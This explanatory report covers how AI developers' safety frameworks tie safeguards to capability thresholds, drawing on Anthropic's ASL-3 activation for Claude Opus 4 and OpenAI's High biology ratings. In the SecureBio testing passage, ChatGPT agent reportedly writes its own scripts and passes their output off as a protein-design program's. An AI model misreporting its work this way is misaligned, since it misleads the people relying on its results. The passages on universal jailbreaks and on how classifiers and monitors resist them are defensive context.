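# When AI developers apply stricter safeguards than their own thresholds require

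## How safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the protections it will add once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and took the idea from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and by 2025 twelve companies had a framework of some kind. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws in California and the European Union now build on them.

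Since 2025, developers have repeatedly applied stricter safeguards to models without establishing that the models were dangerous enough to need them. In some cases the developer did more than its framework required, while in others it followed the framework's rule for cases of doubt. Telling these apart requires knowing how the frameworks work.

### If-then commitments

Looking back on its policy after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had set out to write rules for risks that did not exist yet. It used if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model turns out to have a certain ability, the developer will have certain protections ready. In practice, the developer tests the model, compares the results with a level fixed in advance (the capability threshold), and applies the set of protections for that level (the safeguard tier).

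Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If the model qualified, staff identified the most likely ways it could be misused and tested a version without its safety training, because an attacker might steal the model or find a jailbreak (a way of getting around its refusals). They tried to get the best performance that a realistic attacker could get, and informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then received a report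 and decided which tier applied. If the stricter tier applied but was not ready, Anthropic had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance or, if it could not, withdraw the model.

Anthropic calls its numbered tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every Anthropic model had to meet at least ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, enforcing a usage policy, and having enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 sets much stricter standards for deployment and security. The deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model. To meet this standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Vetted users can receive a version with fewer blocks, an arrangement called trusted access. The security safeguards must protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the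 trained model, from criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not from a state programme that specifically targets Anthropic. Anthropic expected the security work alone to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees.

The most important threshold for ASL-3 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it when it gains "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as people with an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic has since rewritten the surrounding policy, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still listed as current in December 2026, keeps the ASL-3 protections and a very similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons. For more capable future models, Anthropic now describes the argument for safety that a developer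 should be able to make, instead of fixing a list of controls in advance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, such a model would give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of risk, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a novel pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI must have working safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt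 further development until it has specified them.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. From the start, it paired them with early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one (Google DeepMind, 2024).

### Why test results seldom settle the matter

All these thresholds concern the model's uplift, which is what a person can do in the real world with the model that they could not do without it. To measure uplift directly, a developer needs a laboratory, a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one, and two groups of novices, one working with the model and one without. A developer can quickly run automated tests on every new model, but in biology these mostly measure knowledge.

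Failing a knowledge test is nearly conclusive evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a model that cannot answer written questions about growing a virus will be little use to someone trying to grow one. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability, since the person would still need the materials, the manual skill and some way of noticing what went wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) likewise states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass does not establish that it has.

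This lopsidedness did no harm as long as models failed the tests. In April 2025, OpenAI could still write that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. But in February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, and that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, or argue strongly from those tests alone that it was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

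Even a good test can understate what a model can do. A developer measures what its own staff can get out of the model at the time, and outsiders may later get more with better prompts or better software around the model. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability. Anthropic required a model to be far enough below the threshold that ordinary, widely accessible improvements were unlikely to bring it there later, but admitted that the effects of such improvements are very hard to estimate. The developer thus has to show how far the model is from the threshold, even though its tests cannot reliably show whether the model has already crossed it.

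### Four acts that look alike

A developer with results like these can do several things that outsiders would all describe as applying more protection than the model needed.

A developer can prepare a tier of safeguards before any model needs it. This is *early preparation*, and it doesn't require the developer to decide whether any model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024, when all its models still fell under ASL-2, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3, including the four layers of screening and monitoring it meant to build. OpenAI's framework commits the company to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision.

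A developer can apply a stricter tier of safeguards to a model because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This is a *precautionary rating*, which means the developer has tried and failed to show that the model is not dangerous, but has not found that it is.

A developer can judge a model to be below a threshold and apply the threshold's protections anyway, which makes the step a *voluntary upgrade*. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026. Its policy at the time required a written argument about the risk of sabotage by a model once that model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this but still published a sabotage risk report on it, explaining that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective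 judgement than it liked. The report was not purely voluntary, since Anthropic had promised such reports a few months earlier, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

Finally, a developer can impose an *added restriction* that isn't part of any tier, such as keeping a finished model from the general public. Anthropic allows for this in its current policy, which lists a few situations in which it will delay development or deployment and states that it may hold back in others.

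Over-compliance means doing more than the applicable rule requires. Added restrictions usually qualify, as do voluntary upgrades unless another commitment requires them, but early preparation usually does not. Precautionary ratings, which make up most of the disputed decisions, may or may not qualify.

### One model, two policies

When it is unclear whether a model is above a capability threshold, the framework's rule for such cases determines which tier of safeguards applies. A *rule-out test* requires the stricter tier unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold, while a *positive-proof rule* requires it only once the developer has shown that the model is above the threshold.

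Suppose a developer sets its biology threshold at 20 percentage points of uplift, so the stricter tier applies to models that raise a novice's chance of completing a practice laboratory task by at least that much. Its new model, Heron, answers nearly all the written questions correctly. The developer runs a trial with 60 novices. Of the 30 who work with Heron, 9 complete the task, compared with 6 of the 30 who have only a search engine. That is an uplift of 10 points, but because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +32 points. Heron may therefore give novices no help or be well past the threshold. To narrow the interval to 5 points either side, the developer would need around 570 people in each group.

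A rule-out test requires the stricter tier unless the upper end of the interval is below the threshold. A positive-proof rule requires it only if the lower end is at or above the threshold. Here the interval runs from −12 to 32 and the threshold is 20, so the rule-out test requires the stricter tier and the positive-proof rule does not. A developer that applies the stricter tier is therefore complying under the rule-out test, where anything less would be a breach, but over-complying under the positive-proof rule.

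| Interval for uplift | Under a rule-out test | Under a positive-proof rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wholly below 20 points | Stricter tier is over-compliance | Stricter tier is over-compliance |
| Reaches from below 20 to 20 or more | Stricter tier is required | Stricter tier is over-compliance |
| Wholly at 20 points or above | Stricter tier is required | Stricter tier is required |

The policies differ only in the middle row, where tests neither show nor rule out that a model has passed the threshold. When models improve faster than the tests do, more models fall into that row, and the choice of rule then matters more than exactly where the threshold is set. In these uncertain cases, a rule-out test burdens the developer and its customers with blocked answers and delays, while a positive-proof rule leaves the risk with whoever would be harmed if the model were past the threshold.

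Real frameworks are less precise than this. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a clear rule-out test. If the company could not establish that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic allowed that it might be unable to rule the risk out for a long period, even if nothing showed its models to be close to the threshold. But the policy contained no number like the 20 points above, and two company officers decided whether the evidence was good enough.

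OpenAI's framework is harder to classify. OpenAI left the decision to "holistic judgment" by an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The framework lists three possible next steps for the group: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. That passage does not specify what happens if the deeper research is also inconclusive. A year later, OpenAI wrote that it had treated models as past a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule that out. This describes what OpenAI had done, and it is not obvious that the company had committed to keep doing it.

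Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They concluded that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company has kept them. For some decisions, the rules may therefore be too vague to determine whether a company exceeded them.

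A single word in a threshold can determine whether a developer has acted before its own rule requires. Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company may either "observe or expect", so a forecast is enough to meet it. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing in which the company based this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

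Assessing each of the 2025 and 2026 decisions therefore means working out what the version of the developer's framework then in force required, given the evidence the developer had at the time.

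## Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. The decision goes back to the February launch of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had judged 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to release it under ASL-2. But the model had shown some improvement on tasks that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon, and the company expected its models to approach or cross the threshold soon.

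*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report Anthropic published with Opus 4, explains that after launching 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted to be ready to apply the protections before a model required them. It also expected to revise them repeatedly and wanted to start that process.

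Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 during training and based its assessment on the scores that any of them achieved. One team wrote up the results and another criticised the write-up. Anthropic then released Opus 4 under ASL-3, which its *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models calls a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was past the threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out. It was still testing the model and might return it to ASL-2 if the results allowed. On the same day, it released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2 because it judged that the model's relevant abilities had not improved enough to require stricter safeguards.

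### What the biology tests found

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

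The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of the control group's score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had judged an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and associated 5 or more with significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant made at least one critical error, but Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

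The size of the trial supports that conclusion. Anthropic reported margins of 11 to 13 percentage points around the three averages. If these are 95% intervals, a rough calculation gives an uplift of about 1.4 to 4.4 for Opus 4 and about 1 (no help at all) to 3 for Sonnet 4, and both ranges include 2.8.

The trial could not have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, either. With the control group at 25%, a fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative marker, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. A written plan is also a weak proxy for a real attempt. Still, few developers had even this much evidence. Of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had run a trial of this kind.

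Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned the models over three days to find where the models would help an attacker. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but that the improvements in Sonnet 4 were too small to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

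Anthropic then ran tests without human participants. In two long virology tasks, the model had to work through a realistic series of steps by itself. Anthropic took a score below 50% as evidence that a model was below the threshold and a score above 80% as evidence that it had passed the threshold. Scores in between called for further evaluation.

| Test | Level of concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
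| Planning trial, multiple of control score | Above 2.8; significant at 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Above 80%; unclear from 50% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Above 80%; unclear from 50% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

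Opus 4 exceeded the upper threshold on one of the two virology tasks. On the knowledge questions, it scored far below the level of concern and slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic considered the grading of that test unreliable. The image questions were no longer informative because 3.7 Sonnet had already outperformed the experts on them. The results don't show that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon, but they don't confidently rule it out either.

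### What the safeguards added

The new protections against misuse mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a model's defences across many questions. Experts had told Anthropic that most of the danger lay in long projects that require repeated help, so the company concentrated on stopping users from extracting a whole chain of instructions rather than trying to block every commonly available fact.

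The central safeguard is a set of classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is producing it. To build them, Anthropic wrote a description of prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that might be legitimate but are relevant to weapons. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic expected them to increase computing costs moderately and to block some requests wrongly.

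Around the classifiers, Anthropic added several slower defences:

- Monitoring programs review conversations after the fact, when they have more time and computing power than the live classifiers.
- Outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks.
- Specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation.
- When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic generates many variations of it and retrains a classifier to block them, aiming to finish within days or weeks.
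- Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on for organisations with trusted access if it finds signs of misuse.

Before the launch, Anthropic tried out the reward scheme on 3.7 Sonnet with the new classifiers in place. This and other testing turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company found remedies for them. It also sent Opus 4 a large set of plainly harmful requests. Without the classifiers, Opus 4 gave slightly more harmful answers than 3.7 Sonnet, partly because it was better at biology. When Anthropic repeated the biology requests with the classifiers on, they blocked all the harmful answers. These were single, simple prompts, so the result is weak evidence that the classifiers would stop a determined attacker.

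Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Most are standard practice at security-conscious companies. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature.

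Anthropic also began to use a more unusual control, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights of a large model take up a lot of storage, a low enough limit would make copying them so slow that the company should notice a thief who had already broken in. The version in place at launch was preliminary. By then 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside the range the company had expected.

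### What the policy already required

In its announcement, *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic described its obligation in two ways. It first wrote that it must apply the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold or if it has not yet determined that the model is far enough below. It later wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. If the policy allowed but did not require ASL-3 for Opus 4, Anthropic was doing more than it had to.

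The text of version 2.2 supports the stronger reading. Its rule-out test uses mandatory language, setting out what Anthropic "will" do. The glossary defines ASL-3 as the safeguards required when a model "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". The deployment section permits a release only if the model is sufficiently far from the threshold, or if Anthropic has put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model does not need anything stricter. It makes no exception for releasing a model under ASL-2 while the company finishes testing.

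The word "choose" in one of Anthropic's footnotes suggests that the safeguards were optional, but it is a poor reason to read the obligation that way. Anthropic wrote that during long periods of uncertainty it might "thus choose to implement" the safeguards. The verb is loose, and the footnote is attached to the sentence containing the obligation.

Once Anthropic found that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, it had to apply ASL-3 or hold the model back. Releasing the model under ASL-3 was precautionary, but it did not go beyond the policy. Anthropic had gone beyond the policy earlier, after launching 3.7 Sonnet, when it decided to apply ASL-3 to its next top model whatever the tests found. If the tests had shown Opus 4 to be clearly below the threshold, ASL-3 would have been a voluntary upgrade.

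Starting early also let Anthropic sell its best model while it was still unclear whether the model had reached the capability threshold for ASL-3. If the safeguards had not been ready, the company would have needed interim measures or a later launch.

In *Claude 4 You*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for acting without waiting for conclusive evidence, and argued that a company that might need ASL-3 soon needs it now. This is a fair defence of the early preparation, but by the time of the release, Anthropic's own rule did not allow it to wait for such evidence.

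The finding itself still left room for judgement. Anthropic's reading was cautious, but it was also the more natural one. A company that wanted to avoid ASL-3 could have pointed out that an uplift of 2.53 is below 2.8, and that Opus 4 did no better than older models on the knowledge questions. It would have had a harder time explaining away the virology score of 83% and the specialists' report.

The ASL-2 rating of Sonnet 4 is harder to defend. The policy required evidence that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, yet Sonnet 4 scored in the unclear range on both virology tasks. Anthropic commented that those scores were below the level that would indicate a crossing, but that is the test for a rule that requires stricter safeguards only once a crossing is proven. In the planning trial, participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the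 one Anthropic released. Anthropic did have other evidence, above all the specialists' view that Sonnet 4 was similar to 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But if Anthropic departed from its rule-out test in May 2025, it did so by requiring too little evidence that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold.

### The change to the security standard

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release of Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by changing which insiders the company had to guard against. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, a term that covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An employee therefore counts as sophisticated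 because of their job role, even without any particular skill at theft. The policy does not specify how many employees this covers.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision and explained it in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was mainly concerned that large numbers of people might get access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so these employees added little to the risk. Anthropic's threshold on automated AI research also called for ASL-3 security. There, the company was concerned about sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

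Critics objected to both the relaxed requirement and its timing. Criminal gangs, which the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own staff may not be secure against gangs either. Thieves might also steal the weights for commercial reasons and then pass them on, so the model could eventually reach the many users Anthropic was worried about. A company that relaxes a requirement days before it has to meet it also gives people reason to suspect that it couldn't have met the old one.

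The first objection has some merit, but requiring a second person to approve access to the weights directly defends against a single hijacked account. Outsiders cannot settle the objection about timing, because Anthropic's activation report gives no date for the finding that triggered ASL-3, and they cannot compare the controls in place that week with the earlier wording. Anthropic may have met the old standard and found it too burdensome to maintain, or it may have fallen short.

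The narrower wording led to another dispute, about staff at the cloud companies that host Claude, such as Amazon and Google. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" means people who work at Anthropic, so the exclusion doesn't cover cloud companies' employees and Anthropic still has to protect the weights from them.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next tier up, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, pointed out that the company had dropped this promise from later versions of the policy. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic later added that the current version included capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, the current version lacked the tests to give warning of those thresholds,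 which the original promise had also covered.

When the article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked whether Anthropic had broken the promise, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. Under version 2.2, the same safeguards apply in either case. The distinction matters only for promises that depend on a model actually reaching the level, and a precautionary rating can leave it unclear whether those promises apply yet.

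These disputes make the activation harder to praise. Anthropic itself set both when ASL-3 applies and what it requires, and it loosened part of the standard in the same month that it first applied it.

### What became of the provisional rating

Anthropic has neither confirmed nor withdrawn the rating of Opus 4. It had said that it would keep evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the protections, but it soon turned to later models and higher thresholds. In August 2025 it released Claude Opus 4.1, and the *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* lists tests for ruling out ASL-4 first among the biology results. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November, Anthropic ran a virology trial with human participants to check for ASL-4. The biology tests for that model no longer included the acquisition-planning trial, which had left the ASL-3 question open for Opus 4. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus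 4.5* that keeping the model at ASL-3 had been "a non-trivial decision", and that the company was already preparing for ASL-4.

Incentives help explain why nobody settled whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. A decisive trial would have needed far more than ten people in each group, and at best it would have allowed Anthropic to remove existing safeguards from a model it would soon replace. Finding that Opus 4 had passed the threshold would have changed nothing, since the safeguards were already on. A company in that position has good reason to spend its testing budget on the next threshold, where the result still affects what it must do.

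In a later account of its biosecurity work, Anthropic still described the step as a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic kept ASL-3 protections when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and GovAI pointed out that these apply regardless of what competitors do. The corresponding threshold is now called CB-1.

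Anthropic made its firmest statement in September 2026, about a much more capable model that it sells as Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and, with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. It wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Sixteen months earlier, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 met the threshold. It held its overall judgement on the newer model's chemical and biological risks with some uncertainty.

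Anthropic did not keep to that wording. It had treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 capabilities and given it the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 judgement, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again said that the company would "treat" the model as having those capabilities. Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 on its biology tests, so the softer verb probably doesn't mean that it thought the newer model much less dangerous. It gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had built for the Fable models.

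In June 2026, Anthropic still thought Claude Sonnet 5 could give less able attackers only limited help, though it was uncertain. By September it was treating Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, according to Anthropic's (2026) summary of the model, so the cheaper Sonnet line came under the protections that Sonnet 4 had lacked.

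## OpenAI's "High" biology rating, from July 2025

In June 2025, four weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create biological threats. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) acknowledges that the company's assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make such weapons. OpenAI had already put early versions of the planned safeguards on several existing models, including o3, a reasoning model it had released in April and still rated below High.

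OpenAI gave its first High biology rating on 17 July to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and work with a user's files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, though Fortune (2025) reported that the rating meant it could. OpenAI called its approach precautionary. On 7 August it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating, with the same caveat about the evidence.

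### How ChatGPT agent did on the biology tests

Most of OpenAI's own tests consist of questions that normally take laboratory experience to answer. OpenAI ran the main tests on a version of the model that it had trained not to refuse, and compared the scores with those of human experts. The consensus figures below are the scores a group of experts would get by giving its most common answer to each question.

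| Test | Expert scores | ChatGPT agent | Compared with earlier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% on average | Above the experts | No improvement |
| Repairing faulty protocols, 108 questions | 42% median, 54% consensus | Below both | Highest score |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus | Between the two | Same range |
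| Literature searches, 10 questions | Not reported | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

Even the agent's lead in repairing protocols is uncertain. In April, OpenAI published a score of 43% for o3 on that test, which would have put o3 ahead of the agent. By July, OpenAI had done more to stop models from looking up the answers, and o3's score fell.

The literature questions come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent for OpenAI. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so comparisons with o3 on them favour any other model. It judged that the agent performed at about o3's level overall, but did better on tasks that involve finding and combining many sources. Two of its virologists also found that the agent could handle several linked requests at once, from background reading to experimental design. But when the agent failed to install a protein-design program,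 it wrote its own scripts and passed off their output as the program's.

Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the agent. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that beginners would still need practical skill and critical judgement, because the model's mistakes could set back even a partly experienced person by months. They worried most about a persistent, resourceful novice, but the clearest evidence of uplift concerned people with more experience than the novices in OpenAI's threshold.

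### The safeguards that came with the rating

OpenAI expected that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, so it designed the safeguards to wear down and expose someone who kept asking. It trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biology content, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also bans users who seek dangerous material, may report extreme cases to the police, and pays selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks.

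The reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI chose this balance because it preferred blocking some legitimate work to missing an attack. It was building a trusted access programme for scientists whose work would be blocked.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven but had not given the institute the updated system to retest when it launched the product.

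OpenAI also tested how much help novices could get from the agent with its safeguards on. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took two quizzes, on producing the toxin abrin and on anthrax, one with the agent and one without. They averaged 50.5% on abrin with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. These results rule out a large effect, but they don't measure how much the model would have helped without safeguards.

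OpenAI clearly went beyond the High threshold's requirements by also building protections against experts who want help with known biological threats, a danger its advisers had raised but the threshold doesn't cover. OpenAI requires both security controls and safeguards against misuse for a High model. But it described the agent's security controls in nearly the same words it had used in June, when all its models were below High, so readers can't tell whether the rating changed those controls.

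### Why the agent and not o3

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its consultant Nikki Teran commended OpenAI for choosing the High rating "even without definitive evidence of risk", but asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly the company would catch an attacker.

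Three months earlier, in April, OpenAI had faced a similar decision about o3. It wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but its Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 did not reach High. OpenAI used the same version of the Preparedness Framework for both decisions.

OpenAI's explanation was that small improvements add up. If a company compares each model only with the one before, its models can cross a threshold without any single release looking much more dangerous than the last. This is a good reason to stop relying on such comparisons, but it doesn't explain why the line should fall between o3 and the agent.

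The agent's tools are a better explanation for its High rating. SecureBio's testers thought that the ability to search and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor, and o3 was weaker at this. But the tools don't explain why OpenAI also rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), SecureBio found that model broadly similar to o3. It scored 41.4% on a virology benchmark (o3 scored 42.0%), 53.7% on questions about human pathogens (o3 scored 58.3%), and 47.6% on a set of very hard biology questions (o3 scored 44.1%). OpenAI said it gave GPT-5 the rating "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

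The remaining explanation, that the safeguards were ready by July, fits the timing best. OpenAI had used early versions of them on o3 to improve the monitors and, in its words, "work out the kinks" in human review. It could then apply them to all of the agent's traffic. If it had rated o3 High in April, its framework would have barred the release until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI has not said that this influenced o3's rating, and a borderline result could have been rated either way in good faith. But a company has a strong reason to rate its model just below the threshold until its safeguards work.

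The agent's rating was precautionary in the sense used for Opus 4, since OpenAI thought the model might have crossed the threshold. GPT-5's was closer to a voluntary upgrade, because OpenAI described the model as still on the cusp. It is unclear whether either rating went beyond the framework, because OpenAI had not settled whether doubt requires a High rating. In April, OpenAI kept o3 below High for lack of proof, and by that standard both later ratings were over-compliance. If doubt required a High rating, as it did in July, OpenAI should probably have rated o3 High too.

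### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

While OpenAI was making these decisions, researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts were measuring uplift directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the end product was a harmless virus. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The rest could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

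Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

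Other results leaned in favour of AI:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got there about six days sooner.
- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- Pooling all five tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

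The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial had too few successes to settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. They also warned against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models, better tools built around them and more practised users could increase the help that novices get. The participants may not have got the most out of the models, and two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image.

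For the 2025 ratings, the trial is most informative about o3 and its contemporaries, because participants got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and the researchers do not list ChatGPT agent among the models. The results support OpenAI's caveat. If models of that generation had transformed what an ordinary beginner could do in a laboratory, the trial would probably have detected it. It could have missed a smaller effect, and OpenAI has never published a figure for how much help counts as meaningful.

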